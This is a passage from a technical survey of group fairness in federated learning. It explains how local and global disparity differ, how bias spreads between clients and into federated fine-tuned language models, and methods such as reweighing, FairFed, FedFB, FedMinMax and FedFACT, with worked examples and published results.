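Experiments support the prediction that some clients lose by joining. On CIFAR-10, *Adaptive collaboration for online personalized distributed learning with heterogeneous clients* (2025) reports 58.5% accuracy for standalone training, 28.9% for FedAvg and 63.9% when clients collaborated selectively. Those clients were simulated, but results on medical data were similar. On the pancreatic cancer records, existing federated methods did worse on average than standalone training, while nearly all of the 25 health centres described earlier gained from personalised models, as the theory predicts.

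The evidence on free-riding is much thinner. Karimireddy and colleagues calculated their equilibria numerically, and Blum and colleagues made a simulated client hold back data. Neither study observed organisations deciding how much data to collect. Research on rewards has a similar gap. Among 26 papers on collaborative fairness, Taik and colleagues found only one with experiments on data relevant to its stated application.

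Hospitals may well free-ride less than the theory predicts, because they record most of their data to treat patients and would do so without a federation. The prediction is more plausible for work they do specially for the federation, such as labelling scans.

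## How discrimination against groups arises and spreads

A model that works well for every bank in a federation may still treat one group of loan applicants worse than another. A bank can leave a federation that serves it badly, but its applicants usually have no such choice. The size of the gap between groups depends on whether one measures it at each client or across the whole federation. A model can have no gap at any client and a large gap overall, or the reverse.

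### Fair at each bank, unfair overall

Suppose two banks use the same model and serve two groups of people, X and Y:

| | Applicants from X | Approved | Applicants from Y | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 1 | 800 | 480 (60%) | 200 | 120 (60%) |
| Bank 2 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 800 | 240 (30%) |
| Both banks | 1,000 | 540 (54%) | 1,000 | 360 (36%) |

Each bank approves the two groups at the same rate, so both local demographic parity gaps are zero. The global gap is 0.18 because most applicants from group Y go to the bank with the lower approval rate.

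Suppose that two banks each have 500 applicants from group X and 500 from group Y. Bank 1 approves 70% of X and 50% of Y, and Bank 2 approves 50% of X and 70% of Y. Both groups have an overall approval rate of 60%, so the global gap is zero, but the local gap at each bank is 0.20. Bank 2's higher approval rate for Y does not help an applicant from Y whom Bank 1 rejects.

A model can also satisfy equalised odds at every client but violate it globally. Suppose again that, among applicants who would repay, 80% of those from X are at Bank 1 and 80% of those from Y are at Bank 2. If the model approves 90% of these applicants at Bank 1 and 70% at Bank 2, whatever their group, the overall true positive rates are 86% for X and 74% for Y. The model is worse at Bank 2, which is a failure of performance fairness, and this creates a gap between the groups because they mostly use different banks. FedAvg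 could easily cause this if a minority group is concentrated at a few small clients with unusual data.

### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, explain these cases by splitting disparity into three parts. They measure global disparity by the mutual information $I(A;\hat Y)$, which is how much a person's prediction $\hat Y$ reveals about their group $A$, in bits. It is zero exactly when the demographic parity gap is zero. Local disparity is $I(A;\hat Y\mid S)$, where $S$ is the client the person belongs to. This is the average of the clients' own disparities, weighted by their numbers of records. The two measures share one part:

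$$I(A;\hat Y)=\text{unique}+\text{redundant}$$

$$I(A;\hat Y\mid S)=\text{unique}+\text{masked}$$

Unique, redundant and masked disparity can't be negative. Unique disparity is the lowest local disparity possible when each group's overall approval rate and its distribution among clients stay fixed. It is part of both local and global disparity. Redundant disparity is information about a person's group that the prediction and the client both carry. Masked disparity appears only when the prediction and the client are considered together.

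The table starts with a simpler case from Hamman and Dutta, in which men and women are evenly spread across two banks and both banks approve only men. It then shows where the two examples fit in this scheme.

| Example | Global | Local | Unique | Redundant | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both banks approve only men | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank 1 approves 60%, Bank 2 approves 30% | 0.024 | 0 | 0 | 0.024 | 0 |
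| The banks favour opposite groups | 0 | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.030 |

The values for the two examples look small because disparity measured in bits grows roughly with the square of the gap. Hamman and Dutta also give a more extreme redundant case, in which one bank has 90% women and rejects everyone, and the other has 90% men and approves everyone. Global disparity in this case is 0.53 bits, and local disparity is still zero.

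Real models usually have all three kinds of disparity. Hamman and Dutta trained models with FedAvg on the Adult census data, divided between two clients. When both clients had about the same share of women, the disparity was mostly unique. As the shares moved apart, unique disparity fell and the other two kinds rose.

### What it costs to have both

Once the local gaps are closed, any remaining global disparity is redundant disparity. If every client serves the same mix of groups, redundant disparity is zero, so closing the local gaps also closes the global one. Closing the global gap, however, leaves any masked disparity in place. Achieving both local and global fairness requires eliminating all three parts of the disparity.

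This is always possible, since a model that approves everyone has no gap of either kind, but it can reduce accuracy. In the first example, suppose that 60% of each group at Bank 1 and 30% of each group at Bank 2 would repay, and that the model identifies them perfectly. Local fairness then does not reduce accuracy. Closing the global gap requires changing at least 180 of the 2,000 decisions, which lowers accuracy to 91% at best. If the model approved 180 more people from Y at Bank 2 to close this gap, it would approve 52.5% of Y there and only 30% of X. Removing both the local and global gaps requires the two banks to approve the same share of applicants, which means at least 300 wrong decisions and an accuracy of at most 85%.

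This particular conflict comes from demographic parity. A perfect model has no equalised odds gap at either bank or overall, so it would not have to change any decisions to meet that criterion. Real models make errors, though, and these can differ between clients and groups.

Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, measured local and global gaps in predicting who has public health insurance, using data from 50 US states. Under FedAvg, the gap in true positive rates between white and non-white people averaged 0.103 within states and was 0.062 overall. Adjusting the predictions to close only the global gap reduced it to 0.001 but raised the average local gap to 0.163.

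One experiment divided a set of skin images among five clients by patients' age. When women made up 40% of every client's patients, reducing both the local and global gaps from 0.3 to 0.05 lowered accuracy by 5.5% of its initial value. When the share of women ranged from 10% to 90% across clients, the same reduction lowered accuracy by 8.1%. In a related finding, *LoGoFair* (2025) reports that local and global gaps move closer together as clients' data become more alike.

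### Federated, centralised and standalone models compared

Any model can discriminate under these definitions. Chang and Shokri ran the most detailed comparison to test whether federated training itself adds to that discrimination. They treated the 50 US states and Puerto Rico as 51 clients, each with 1,000 census records for training and 2,000 for testing. Small neural networks predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, had public health coverage or had a job. Every client trained in every round. They also tested age prediction on the celebrity photographs in CelebA.

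The table gives the equalised odds gap, measured on each client's own population and averaged over clients and five training runs.

| Task and sensitive attribute | Standalone | Centralised | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 0.146 | 0.177 | 0.198 |
| Income, race | 0.506 | 0.478 | 0.514 |
| Health coverage, sex | 0.042 | 0.034 | 0.029 |
| Health coverage, race | 0.226 | 0.170 | 0.161 |
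| Employment, sex | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| Employment, race | 0.374 | 0.243 | 0.237 |
| Age from photographs, sex | 0.219 | 0.222 | 0.264 |

According to the paper's abstract, clients experience more bias in federated learning than in centralised training. This holds for the income and photograph tasks. But for health coverage and employment, the gaps under federated learning are about equal to or slightly below those under centralised training, and well below those under standalone training. On these two tasks, joining improved both accuracy and group fairness for clients.

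Even for income and sex, federation explains only part of the increase. The gap rises by 0.052 from standalone to federated training, but 0.031 of that already appears when the clients pool their data. The remaining 0.021 is smaller than the centralised result's standard deviation between runs (0.030). The demographic parity gaps are firmer evidence because their standard deviations were 0.008 or less. These gaps were 0.167 with standalone training, 0.203 with centralised training and 0.217 with federated training. Accuracy also rose, from 73.8% with standalone training to 78.7% with centralised training and 78.5% with federated training, and a more accurate model may pick up more of the real difference in income between men and women.

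The very large gaps for race are probably partly due to small samples. The measure is the largest difference between any two of nine racial groups, and 2,000 test records from one state may include only a few people from some groups. This inflates the gaps under all three kinds of training, so comparisons along a row are more reliable than the values themselves.

Chang and Shokri also tried five alternatives to FedAvg on the income task. Four of them, including FedNova and FedProx, had gaps of 0.199 to 0.203 for sex, so these corrections for client drift did not help. SCAFFOLD's gap was only 0.099, but its accuracy of 69.5% was lower than that of the standalone models.

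It is less clear why income differs from the other census tasks. The mix of groups varied more between clients in the income data, which suggests that differences between clients are the cause. *Questionable Fairness in Federated Learning* (Alharbi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) also attributes unfairness in federated models to non-IID data. But when Chang and Shokri divided the photographs at random, the federated gap was still larger than the centralised one. The census comparison is also imperfect, because the centralised models for health coverage and employment used a learning rate a hundred times smaller than the federated models did.

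A shared model can also make predictions less fair for some clients even when no client has done anything wrong. *Friends in Unexpected Places* (2024) analyses two clusters of clients whose data follow different normal distributions. With equal numbers of each label, the single FedAvg model consistently widened the gap in true positive rates between groups in one of the clusters. The model applies one decision threshold to both clusters, and a threshold that suits their average can separate the groups within one of them.

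### How bias spreads from a few clients

Results varied widely between clients, which the averages don't show. On the income task, nearly every client gained accuracy by joining, but most ended up with a larger gap between men and women than in their standalone models. The gap tended to shrink for clients that had the largest standalone gaps and grow for those that had small ones. Chang and Shokri call this bias propagation, meaning that the bias of a few clients reaches the rest through the shared model.

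The correlation between a client's standalone gap and its benefit from joining is weak evidence for this, because the benefit is itself calculated as the standalone gap minus the federated gap. If the federated gap were 0.20 at every client, a client with a standalone gap of 0.30 would gain 0.10 and one with a gap of 0.05 would lose 0.15, so the correlation would be perfect regardless of what caused the federated gap.

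Their measure of influence is more direct. In each round, they left client $i$'s update out of the average and recorded how the gap at client $j$ changed:

$$I_{i,j}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\Delta(w_{t,-i},D_j)-\Delta(w_t,D_j)\right]$$

Here $w_t$ is the shared model after round $t$, $w_{t,-i}$ is the same average without client $i$, and $D_j$ is client $j$'s population. Client $i$ has a positive influence on client $j$ if leaving client $i$ out would raise the gap at client $j$. Clients with large standalone gaps mostly had a negative influence on others, and clients with small gaps had a positive one. The harm from the five most biased clients accumulated throughout training.

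In each round, local training and averaging had opposite effects on the gap. For the least biased client, training on its own data narrowed the gap and averaging then widened it again. The reverse happened for the most biased client. Averaging therefore moved all the clients towards a common level of bias, much as it moves the three hospitals towards a common value of $w$. The influence measure doesn't show what would have happened if a biased client had never joined, because each round starts from a model that all the clients have trained.

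### Bias in 6% of the parameters

Chang and Shokri estimated how much each input contributed to the income model's predictions, to find out what the biased clients were passing on. Being recorded as male pushed predictions towards a high income, and being recorded as female pushed them towards a low one. The other inputs contributed about equally for men and women. At the most biased client, the federated model relied on sex less than the standalone model did, but more than the centralised model did.

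They then examined the 104 parameters that the network applies directly to the sex input, about 6% of the total of 1,792. Local training at the most biased client made these parameters larger, and local training at the least biased client made them smaller. Multiplying them by a constant in the finished federated model had a dramatic effect:

| The 104 parameters | Accuracy | Equalised odds gap | Demographic parity gap |
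|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied by 0.1 | 77.9% | 0.05 | 0.067 |
| Unchanged | 78.5% | 0.198 | 0.217 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 67% | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Scaling other parameters in the same layer hardly affected the gap. This is good evidence that the model discriminated by using sex directly, and that anyone with access to its parameters could have made the discrimination much worse.

Chang and Shokri's analysis is less informative about where bias sits in models generally. They chose these parameters because they multiply the sex input, and any network that receives sex as an input has some. Many lenders would leave sex and race out of the model, but a postcode can then stand in for race, and the bias could be spread over many more parameters. Chang and Shokri leave that case to future work.

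They also ran tests on skin images from four medical centres, each with 1,500 training images. FedAvg had a larger accuracy gap between men and women than standalone training at every centre. At the third centre, the gap was 13 percentage points, compared with 6 for both standalone and centralised training. But FedAvg was also 6 to 18 points less accurate at every centre, and its accuracy varied by more than 10 points between runs. The federated model had trained badly, so these results may reflect its instability more than bias passing between centres.

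### When federation improves fairness

Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021), in *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that federation can make models fairer. They compared different things, however. Their models all train under a fairness constraint, and they judge them by the global demographic parity gap. They consider three arrangements:

- In the first, each client trains a model that is fair on its own data, and the federation averages the finished models' predictions.
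- In the second, clients apply the same local constraints but train one shared model with FedAvg.
- In the third, one party pools all the data and constrains the global gap directly.

Zeng and colleagues call the first arrangement training without federation. It differs from Chang and Shokri's standalone baseline, in which each client uses only its own unconstrained model.

Averaging models that are each fair on their own client's data can produce a very unfair global model. In one example, two clients of equal size each serve equal numbers from two groups, and a single input determines how likely a person is to deserve a favourable decision. At the first client, the input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 70 in both groups, so approving everyone with a value above 0 is both accurate and fair. At the second client, the groups have means of 3 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1.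 The first client's model would approve 99.9% of one group there and 15.9% of the other, a gap of 0.84. This model has half the weight in the average, and half of all the people are at the second client, so the global gap is about a quarter of 0.84, or 0.21, and tightening the local constraints cannot reduce it.

With FedAvg, the clients have to find one model that is fair on both populations. Zeng and colleagues prove that training a single model this way can achieve a strictly smaller global gap than averaging separate models, if every client has the same mix of groups and the inputs differ enough between clients. Under the same conditions, Hamman and Dutta's redundant disparity disappears, so closing the local gaps also closes the global one.

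Zeng and colleagues prove that when the mix of groups differs between clients, FedAvg with local constraints cannot close the global gap for some distributions, while centralised fair training can. The two banks with approval rates of 60% and 30% have this problem, since each satisfies its own constraint but a global gap of 0.18 remains. In numerical examples, the disadvantage grew as the clients' mixes became more different.

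The proofs assume a single input, two groups, clients of equal size and complete knowledge of the data's distribution. Centralised training also has a somewhat easier task in these proofs, because it has to satisfy only the global constraint. A pooled model could satisfy that constraint and still favour X at one bank and Y at the other.

### Other comparisons with centralised training

Medical studies have mostly found little difference in fairness between federated and centralised models. *FairFML* (2024) divided 7,425 cases of cardiac arrest among four or six sites and measured gender gaps in predicted outcomes. Ordinary FedAvg was fairer than the centralised and standalone models only on certain measures and for certain sites. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications* compared three federated models with a centralised one at two hospital centres, and all four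 had similar patterns across sex, race and age. At both centres, the federated models predicted sepsis, cardiovascular complications and blood clots in the veins significantly better for one sex than for the other. Since the centralised model had a similar pattern, the cause was probably the data or the task.

The more recent *Device-Induced Mobility Heterogeneity and Its Impact on Federated Next-Location Prediction* found that a centralised model had the lowest median error, about 274 metres, which was 8–19% better than the federated models, but a fairness score 6.87% worse than ordinary FedAvg's. The groups compared were phone tiers, not sexes or races, so this is only indirect evidence about discrimination. The result fits Chang and Shokri's findings on health coverage, where pooling the data also did not produce the smallest gaps.

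### Bias in federated language models

A language model can acquire social bias from clients' text as well as from its original training data. *Investigating Social Bias Propagation in Federated Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three clients that fine-tuned a shared model, or trained it further, on their own data. A clean client had ordinary instructions and answers, while a biased client had stereotyped answers about gender, race, religion and other attributes. The study used small open models from 2023 and 2024, with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

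The main test, CrowS-Pairs, measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in a pair. An unbiased model would do so 50% of the time. The table gives the distance from 50 in percentage points, so lower is better. "Ordinary" means fine-tuning the whole model in one place on data with the same proportion of biased text.

| Model | Before | Clean: ordinary | Clean: FedAvg | One third biased: ordinary | One third biased: FedAvg | All biased: ordinary | All biased: FedAvg |
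|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 19.7 | 13.7 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 20.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 18.1 | 17.8 | 19.1 | 19.8 | 19.4 | 18.9 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 17.0 | 14.0 | 16.7 | 19.2 | 18.8 | 18.6 | 17.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 15.5 | 13.0 | 14.4 | 17.9 | 17.5 | 17.6 | 17.3 |

With one biased client out of three, every model became more biased than it had been before fine-tuning. Bias scores were 2.0 to 3.2 points higher than with three clean clients. The server's algorithm mattered less. With one biased client, FedAdam, which adapts the size of the server's steps, scored 0.2 to 1.7 points lower than FedAvg.

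Zhao and colleagues conclude that federated fine-tuning with FedAdam generally produces less bias than ordinary fine-tuning. On CrowS-Pairs, it did so for all four models when all the data were biased, but not always otherwise. When a third of each client's data was biased, LLaMA 3's bias score was 20.6 with FedAdam and 19.0 with ordinary fine-tuning. On clean data, ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score to 13.7, and FedAdam only to 18.3. The FedAvg results suggest a simpler explanation, that federated fine-tuning may just have changed the models less in either direction. On fully biased data, all four models picked up less bias with FedAvg than with ordinary fine-tuning, and on clean data three of the four also lost less bias. With a third of the data biased, FedAvg scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning for two models and lower for the other two.

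Under FedAvg, one biased client produced more bias than three did. This happened with all four models and on a second test, StereoSet, so it is unlikely to be chance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that conflicting data are hard for the model to reconcile. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) also warns that combining updates from clients with different biases can leave the shared model more biased than any single client's. Averaging neural networks' parameters can have this effect, but averaging several models' predictions for the same people cannot, because the gap between groups in the averaged predictions is never larger than the largest gap in any one model's predictions.

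Zhao and colleagues also report that bias scores were 5–7% higher when every client had a mixture of clean and biased data than when one or two clients had all the biased data. But in their results for FedAdam, the mixture produced the lower score in all 16 comparisons, which covered four models, two proportions of biased data and both tests. For example, when one third of the data was biased, Phi-3's CrowS-Pairs score was 16.5 with mixed clients and 18.0 with a single biased client.

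Federated training does not always make a language model's treatment of groups worse. *PluralLLM* (2025) trained a model to predict which answers different groups would prefer, and developers can use these predictions to adjust a language model. The model was about as fair between groups with FedAvg as with centralised training, and it scored close to the ideal on the study's fairness index. CrowS-Pairs, by contrast, measures the probability a model assigns to sentences. A bank that used a fine-tuned model to assess loan applications would still have to compare its approvals and errors across groups, both at its own branches and across the federation.

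## Methods that reduce discrimination against groups

A federation can reduce discrimination before training by changing how much each record counts, during training by changing what the clients or the server do, or after training by adjusting the model's predictions. The methods also differ in what clients must reveal about the groups in their data. A client can correct its own gap between groups without revealing anything extra, but closing the global gap requires totals that no single client has. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) counted 47 works on the subject, the earliest from 2020.

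### Reweighing the training records

Reweighing comes from centralised training. It weights the records so that group and outcome are statistically unrelated in the weighted data. Abay, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Federated Learning*, adapted it for federations. A record from group $a$ with outcome $y$ gets the weight

$$W(a,y)=\frac{n_a\,n_y}{n\,n_{a,y}}$$

where $n$ is the number of records, $n_a$ the number from group $a$, $n_y$ the number with outcome $y$, and $n_{a,y}$ the number with both. If a group has fewer repaid loans than it would have if repayment and group were unrelated, each of its repaid loans gets a weight above 1.

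In local reweighing, each client calculates weights from its own counts of records for each combination of group and outcome, and sends the server only its model. In global reweighing, each client also sends these counts, with noise added for privacy. The server adds them up, calculates one set of weights and returns it to the clients.

Local and global reweighing can give very different weights. In the previous section's example, 60% of both groups repay at Bank 1 and 30% of both groups repay at Bank 2. At Bank 1, 600 of the 1,000 applicants repay, including 480 of the 800 from group X. The local weight for these 480 is $800\times600/(1000\times480)=1$. Every other local weight is also 1, so local reweighing changes nothing. Across both banks, 540 of 1,000 applicants from X repay, compared with 360 of 1,000 from Y. The global weights, which neither bank could have calculated from its own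 records, are 0.83 for a repaid loan from X and 1.25 for one from Y. They bring both groups to a weighted repayment rate of 45%.

Abay and colleagues tested both versions with logistic regression on the Adult census data. When eight clients had similar data, local reweighing brought all four fairness measures within accepted limits, for both sex and race, while accuracy stayed about the same. Bias fell considerably even when only two of the eight clients used it. They then split the data between two clients, one with mostly men and the other with mostly women. Local reweighing still worked when 1% of each client's records came from the smaller group, but it had little or no effect when each client had data on only one sex, because every local weight is then 1. These results are a rough guide, since the fairness measures had standard deviations of about 0.2 over only three runs.

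Local reweighing can also fail when every client has several groups. In *FairFed*, Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues (2021) predicted income with the 50 US states and Puerto Rico as clients. The global gap in true positive rates between white and non-white people was 0.062 under FedAvg and 0.066 with local reweighing. Global reweighing avoids this problem, but the server has to recalculate the weights whenever clients join or leave.

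### Penalties during local training

A client can instead add a penalty for unfairness to the loss it minimises. Abay and colleagues also tried this, with a penalty on how much the predictions depend on the sensitive attribute. Clients again send only their models. The strength of the penalty was difficult to choose. On the Adult data, they set it at 1.25 for sex and 11.5 for race. Stronger penalties sharply reduced the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that suits datasets where one outcome is rare.

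Corbucci, Heikkilä and colleagues (2024), in *PUFFLE*, have the operator choose a target gap $T$ and let each client adjust the penalty to reach it. For each batch, the client measures the demographic parity gap $\Delta$ and takes a step along

$$(1-\lambda)\,\nabla\text{loss}+\lambda\,\nabla\Delta$$

and then updates the strength of the penalty:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\rho\,(\Delta-T)$$

If the target is 0.05, the measured gap is 0.15 and $\rho=1$, $\lambda$ rises by 0.1. Once the gap is below the target, $\lambda$ falls again and the client concentrates on accuracy. (The full method also carries over part of earlier adjustments, and adds noise during training for differential privacy.)

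A client whose records all come from one group cannot measure the gap between groups, so PUFFLE lets it fill in the missing rates with statistics from the federation. To supply these statistics, clients send noisy counts along with their models. The counts can also be used to measure the global gap, although each client's penalty still acts mainly on its own records. In tests on three datasets, PUFFLE reduced unfairness by up to 75% and accuracy by at most 17%. Both figures are extremes, so they do not show the typical trade-off between fairness and accuracy.

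Small subgroups are a problem for any penalty. If a hospital has only a few older women from an ethnic minority, an average over them is mostly noise, and many batches will contain none of them. FedIDA, from Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Fair Federated Learning under Demographic Disparities and Data Imbalance*, combines a penalty with oversampling. Each client divides its records by subgroup and outcome and sets a target number for every combination. Where it has too many records, it samples from them. Where it has too few, it keeps them all and makes synthetic ones by copying a real record and adding random noise to the copy. The penalty then compares the model's scores for people who had the same outcome but belong to different subgroups. (As printed, its formula adds up signed differences, which cancel out. It presumably needs a square.)

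Each client finds its limit by raising the penalty until accuracy falls below 99.5% of its value without the penalty. The whole federation then uses the lowest limit as its penalty. This protects accuracy at every client, but a single client whose accuracy falls quickly as the penalty rises can keep the penalty weak for all the others.

Wu and colleagues report consistent improvements with eight subgroups, some of which made up less than 1% of the records. They also prove that balancing the data probably lowers the measured gap, and that this is more likely with larger targets and fewer subgroups. But the proof holds the model fixed and changes only the data used to evaluate it, so it does not show that training on the balanced data gives a fairer model. Oversampling also can't add information about people the hospital has never treated. If a subgroup has five patients and the target is 200,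 the other 195 records are slight variations on those five.

### Why locally fair models can combine into an unfair one

All of these methods except global reweighing mainly correct each client's own model or data. Zeng and colleagues show with a small example why this may not be enough. In it, three clients have four people each. Each client trains a model that is fair to its own four people, and the three models vote on each decision.

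An example with made-up scores shows what goes wrong. Each client below has two women and two men who apply for a loan, and the scores in bold belong to people who would repay it. Each client approves applicants who score above a cutoff. It sets the cutoff halfway between the highest score among its applicants who would not repay and the lowest score among those who would.

| Client | Women's scores | Men's scores | Cutoff |
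|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, **4** | 2, **6** | 3 |
| 2 | 2, **8** | 2, **8** | 5 |
| 3 | 4, **8** | 6, **8** | 7 |

Each cutoff is perfectly accurate at its own client and approves one woman and one man there. In a vote, an applicant must pass two of the three cutoffs, which means scoring above 5, and averaging the cutoffs also gives 5. But a cutoff of 5 approves two of the six women and four of the six men, a demographic parity gap of 0.33.

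This happens because of the applicants who score 4 or 6. Client 1 approved the woman with 4 and the man with 6, and client 3 rejected both. Each client treated the woman and the man alike, but the combined cutoff falls between their scores. A shared cutoff of 3 would result in two mistakes, the same number as a cutoff of 5, and would approve four women and four men. In Zeng and colleagues' version, the fairer cutoff is also more accurate.

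No client could have found that cutoff alone, because its own cutoff already looked perfect. The remaining methods give the server some measure of the global gap.

### Changing the weights at the server

FairFed, from Ezzeldin and colleagues, leaves it to each client to reduce bias locally, for example by reweighing, and changes how much each client's model counts in the average. Let $F_k$ be client $k$'s local gap in true positive rates and $F$ the global one. The client's weight $\omega_k$ changes in each round according to

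$$\omega_k\leftarrow\omega_k-\beta\,(d_k-\bar d),\qquad d_k=|F-F_k|$$

where $\bar d$ is the average distance over all clients and $\beta$ sets how fast the weights can move. The initial weights are FedAvg's, and the server rescales the new ones to add up to 1. If a client has no gap to measure because one group is missing, the distance between its accuracy and the average accuracy takes the place of $d_k$.

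Suppose three clients with equal weights have local gaps of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, the global gap is 0.12 and $\beta=1$. Their distances from the global gap are 0.10, 0.02 and 0.18, and their new weights are 0.33, 0.41 and 0.25. The client with a gap of 0.10 gains weight, and the fairest client's weight stays the same. FairFed gives more weight to clients whose gap is close to the global one, on the assumption that their local corrections will suit the whole federation.

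The server needs the true global gap between groups, which an average of the local gaps would not give. Clients first add up how many people in each group have the favourable outcome. Each client then calculates its part of the global gap, and secure aggregation reveals only the sum. Clients calculate their own weights, so the server never sees any single client's approval rates.

FedFB, from Zeng and colleagues, changes the weights of groups instead of clients. For each group, the server needs the difference between that group's approval rate and a reference group's. Zeng and colleagues show that the clients can calculate this from the model's losses on each combination of group and outcome, and again the server needs only the total. If the group has a higher approval rate than the reference group, the server increases the weight on its members who should be rejected and decreases the weight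 on those who should be approved. It does the reverse for the reference group. Every client then trains with the new weights, which target the global gap instead of each client's local gap.

The next table shows Ezzeldin and colleagues' own comparison, in which the groups are spread very unevenly across clients. COMPAS contains records of US criminal defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. FedFB adapts FairBatch, a centralised method that clients can also run locally.

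| Method | Adult: accuracy | True positive gap | Demographic parity gap | COMPAS: accuracy | True positive gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 83.5% | 0.174 | 0.176 | 67.4% | 0.065 |
| Global reweighing | 83.4% | 0.030 | 0.123 | 67.3% | 0.060 |
| FedFB | 82.5% | 0.019 | 0.093 | 67.4% | 0.062 |
| FairFed with reweighing | 83.0% | 0.017 | 0.116 | 67.2% | 0.057 |
| FairFed with FairBatch | 82.9% | 0.020 | 0.116 | 65.9% | 0.048 |

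On Adult, all four methods nearly closed the gap in true positive rates and lowered accuracy by a point or less. Global reweighing, the simplest method, did almost as well as the others. The demographic parity gap stayed large because the researchers had tuned the methods for true positive rates instead. On COMPAS, hardly anything changed. The gaps are averages of signed values over 20 runs, so gaps in opposite directions may partly cancel out, and the differences between the best methods are too small to rank them.

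FairFed's results also depend on the local method it builds on. With a different local method, and groups spread evenly across clients, its gap on Adult was 0.187, slightly worse than FedAvg's 0.180. In a test that predicted hospital workers' stress from wearable sensors, FairFed reduced the gap between men and women from 0.199 to 0.004. Accuracy fell from 56.7%, which was already not much better than guessing, to 55.6%.

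Zeng and colleagues tested their FedFB method by measuring how far any group's approval rate was from the overall rate. On the Adult dataset, FedFB reduced this gap from 0.153 to 0.028, while accuracy fell from 82.9% to 80.4%. A centralised fair model reached 0.010 with 81.4% accuracy. A vote between locally fair models reached 0.034 with 82.5% accuracy, so the failure in the three-client example does not always occur.

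On Bank, a dataset of marketing calls, FedFB reduced the disparity from 0.026 to zero with 88.3% accuracy. About 88.3% of the people called turned the offer down, so a model that predicted refusal for everyone would get the same scores. FedFB and the centralised fair model, which had identical results, probably both learned to do this.

### Minimising the loss of the worst-off group

Closing a gap can mean making the better-off group worse off. FedMinMax, from Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, instead minimises the highest loss of any demographic group:

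$$\min_w\ \max_a\ r_a(w)$$

Here $r_a(w)$ is the average loss over everyone in group $a$ across all clients. The server keeps a weight for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. Clients train with these weights and report the model's loss on each of their groups, which reveals more than the sums used in FairFed. The objective is global, and a client can take part even if some groups are missing from its data.

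FedMinMax applies AFL's idea to groups instead of clients, which can matter a lot. Suppose a model has one parameter, whose best value is 10 for group X and 20 for group Y, and the loss is the squared distance from the best value. Suppose also that there are two equally large clients, one with 10% of its people in Y and the other with 30%.

| Objective | Parameter | Loss for X | Loss for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
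| FedAvg | 12 | 4 | 64 |
| AFL | 13 | 9 | 49 |
| FedMinMax | 15 | 25 | 25 |

AFL can put all its weight on the client with more people from group Y, but that group still makes up only 30% of the client's data. Papadaki and colleagues prove that AFL's solution is also the best for the worst-off group if some mixture of the clients has the right proportions of the groups. Such a mixture is certain to exist if every group has a client to itself. It is unlikely to exist in a federation of hospitals where the minority is a small share of every hospital's patients.

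FedMinMax provably matches the performance of centralised minimax training. The theory assumes that people in the same group have the same distribution of data at every client. This assumption would not hold if, for instance, older patients at one hospital were much sicker than those at another. Because the objective concerns losses rather than approval rates, a FedMinMax model can still approve one group more often than another.

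### Separate cutoffs after training

The operator of a finished model can still change who gets a favourable decision. Suppose a model estimates the probability that each applicant would repay. If the estimates are right, the most accurate rule is to approve everyone above ½. To narrow a global demographic parity gap that favours group X, at the lowest cost in accuracy, the federation uses these cutoffs:

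$$\text{X: }\ \tfrac12+\frac{\lambda}{2p_X}\qquad\qquad \text{Y: }\ \tfrac12-\frac{\lambda}{2p_Y}$$

The groups' shares of all applicants are $p_X$ and $p_Y$, and $\lambda$ is just large enough to bring the gap within the limit. With shares of 80% and 20% and $\lambda=0.04$, the cutoffs are 0.525 for X and 0.40 for Y. The smaller group's cutoff moves further because each changed decision has a larger effect on that group's approval rate.

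*LoGoFair* uses this approach for both local and global group fairness. All clients share a global correction, and each client adds a local one for its own population. Each client adjusts its local correction to suit the current global one, and the federation then uses information from all the clients to improve the global correction. An operator can also impose just one of the two fairness requirements.

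Adjusting cutoffs takes little computation and works with a model from any federated algorithm. But the decision-maker must know each applicant's group and treat people with the same estimate differently because of it, which may be illegal. New cutoffs also can't make inaccurate estimates accurate. If the model can't predict which applicants from Y would repay, a lower cutoff raises the group's approval rate by approving many people who wouldn't.

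### FedFACT

FedFACT, from Zhang and colleagues, has one version that works during training and another that works afterwards. It lets the operator set separate limits on the global gap and on each client's local gap. It also handles several groups and predictions with more than two possible outcomes, such as an exam grade.

Both versions describe the model by a confusion matrix for each group at each client, which gives the share of people with each combination of true outcome and prediction. If the 100 men in the loan example that introduced the demographic parity gap had all applied to one bank, their matrix would be:

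| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Would not repay | 0.06 | 0.24 |

The approval rate is the sum of the first column, 0.62, and the error rate is $0.14+0.06=0.20$. Demographic parity, equalised odds and accuracy are all weighted sums of such entries, so one method can handle them all. For demographic parity, FedFACT looks for the most accurate models that satisfy

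$$\left|\Pr(\hat Y=y\mid A=a)-\Pr(\hat Y=y)\right|\le\xi^g$$

$$\left|\Pr(\hat Y=y\mid A=a,K=k)-\Pr(\hat Y=y\mid K=k)\right|\le\xi^k$$

for every prediction $y$, group $a$ and client $k$, where $K$ is the client a person belongs to. These limits compare each group with the overall rate, so two groups can differ by up to twice the limit. A hospital under strict local rules could set a low $\xi^k$ for its own patients without forcing the same value on the others.

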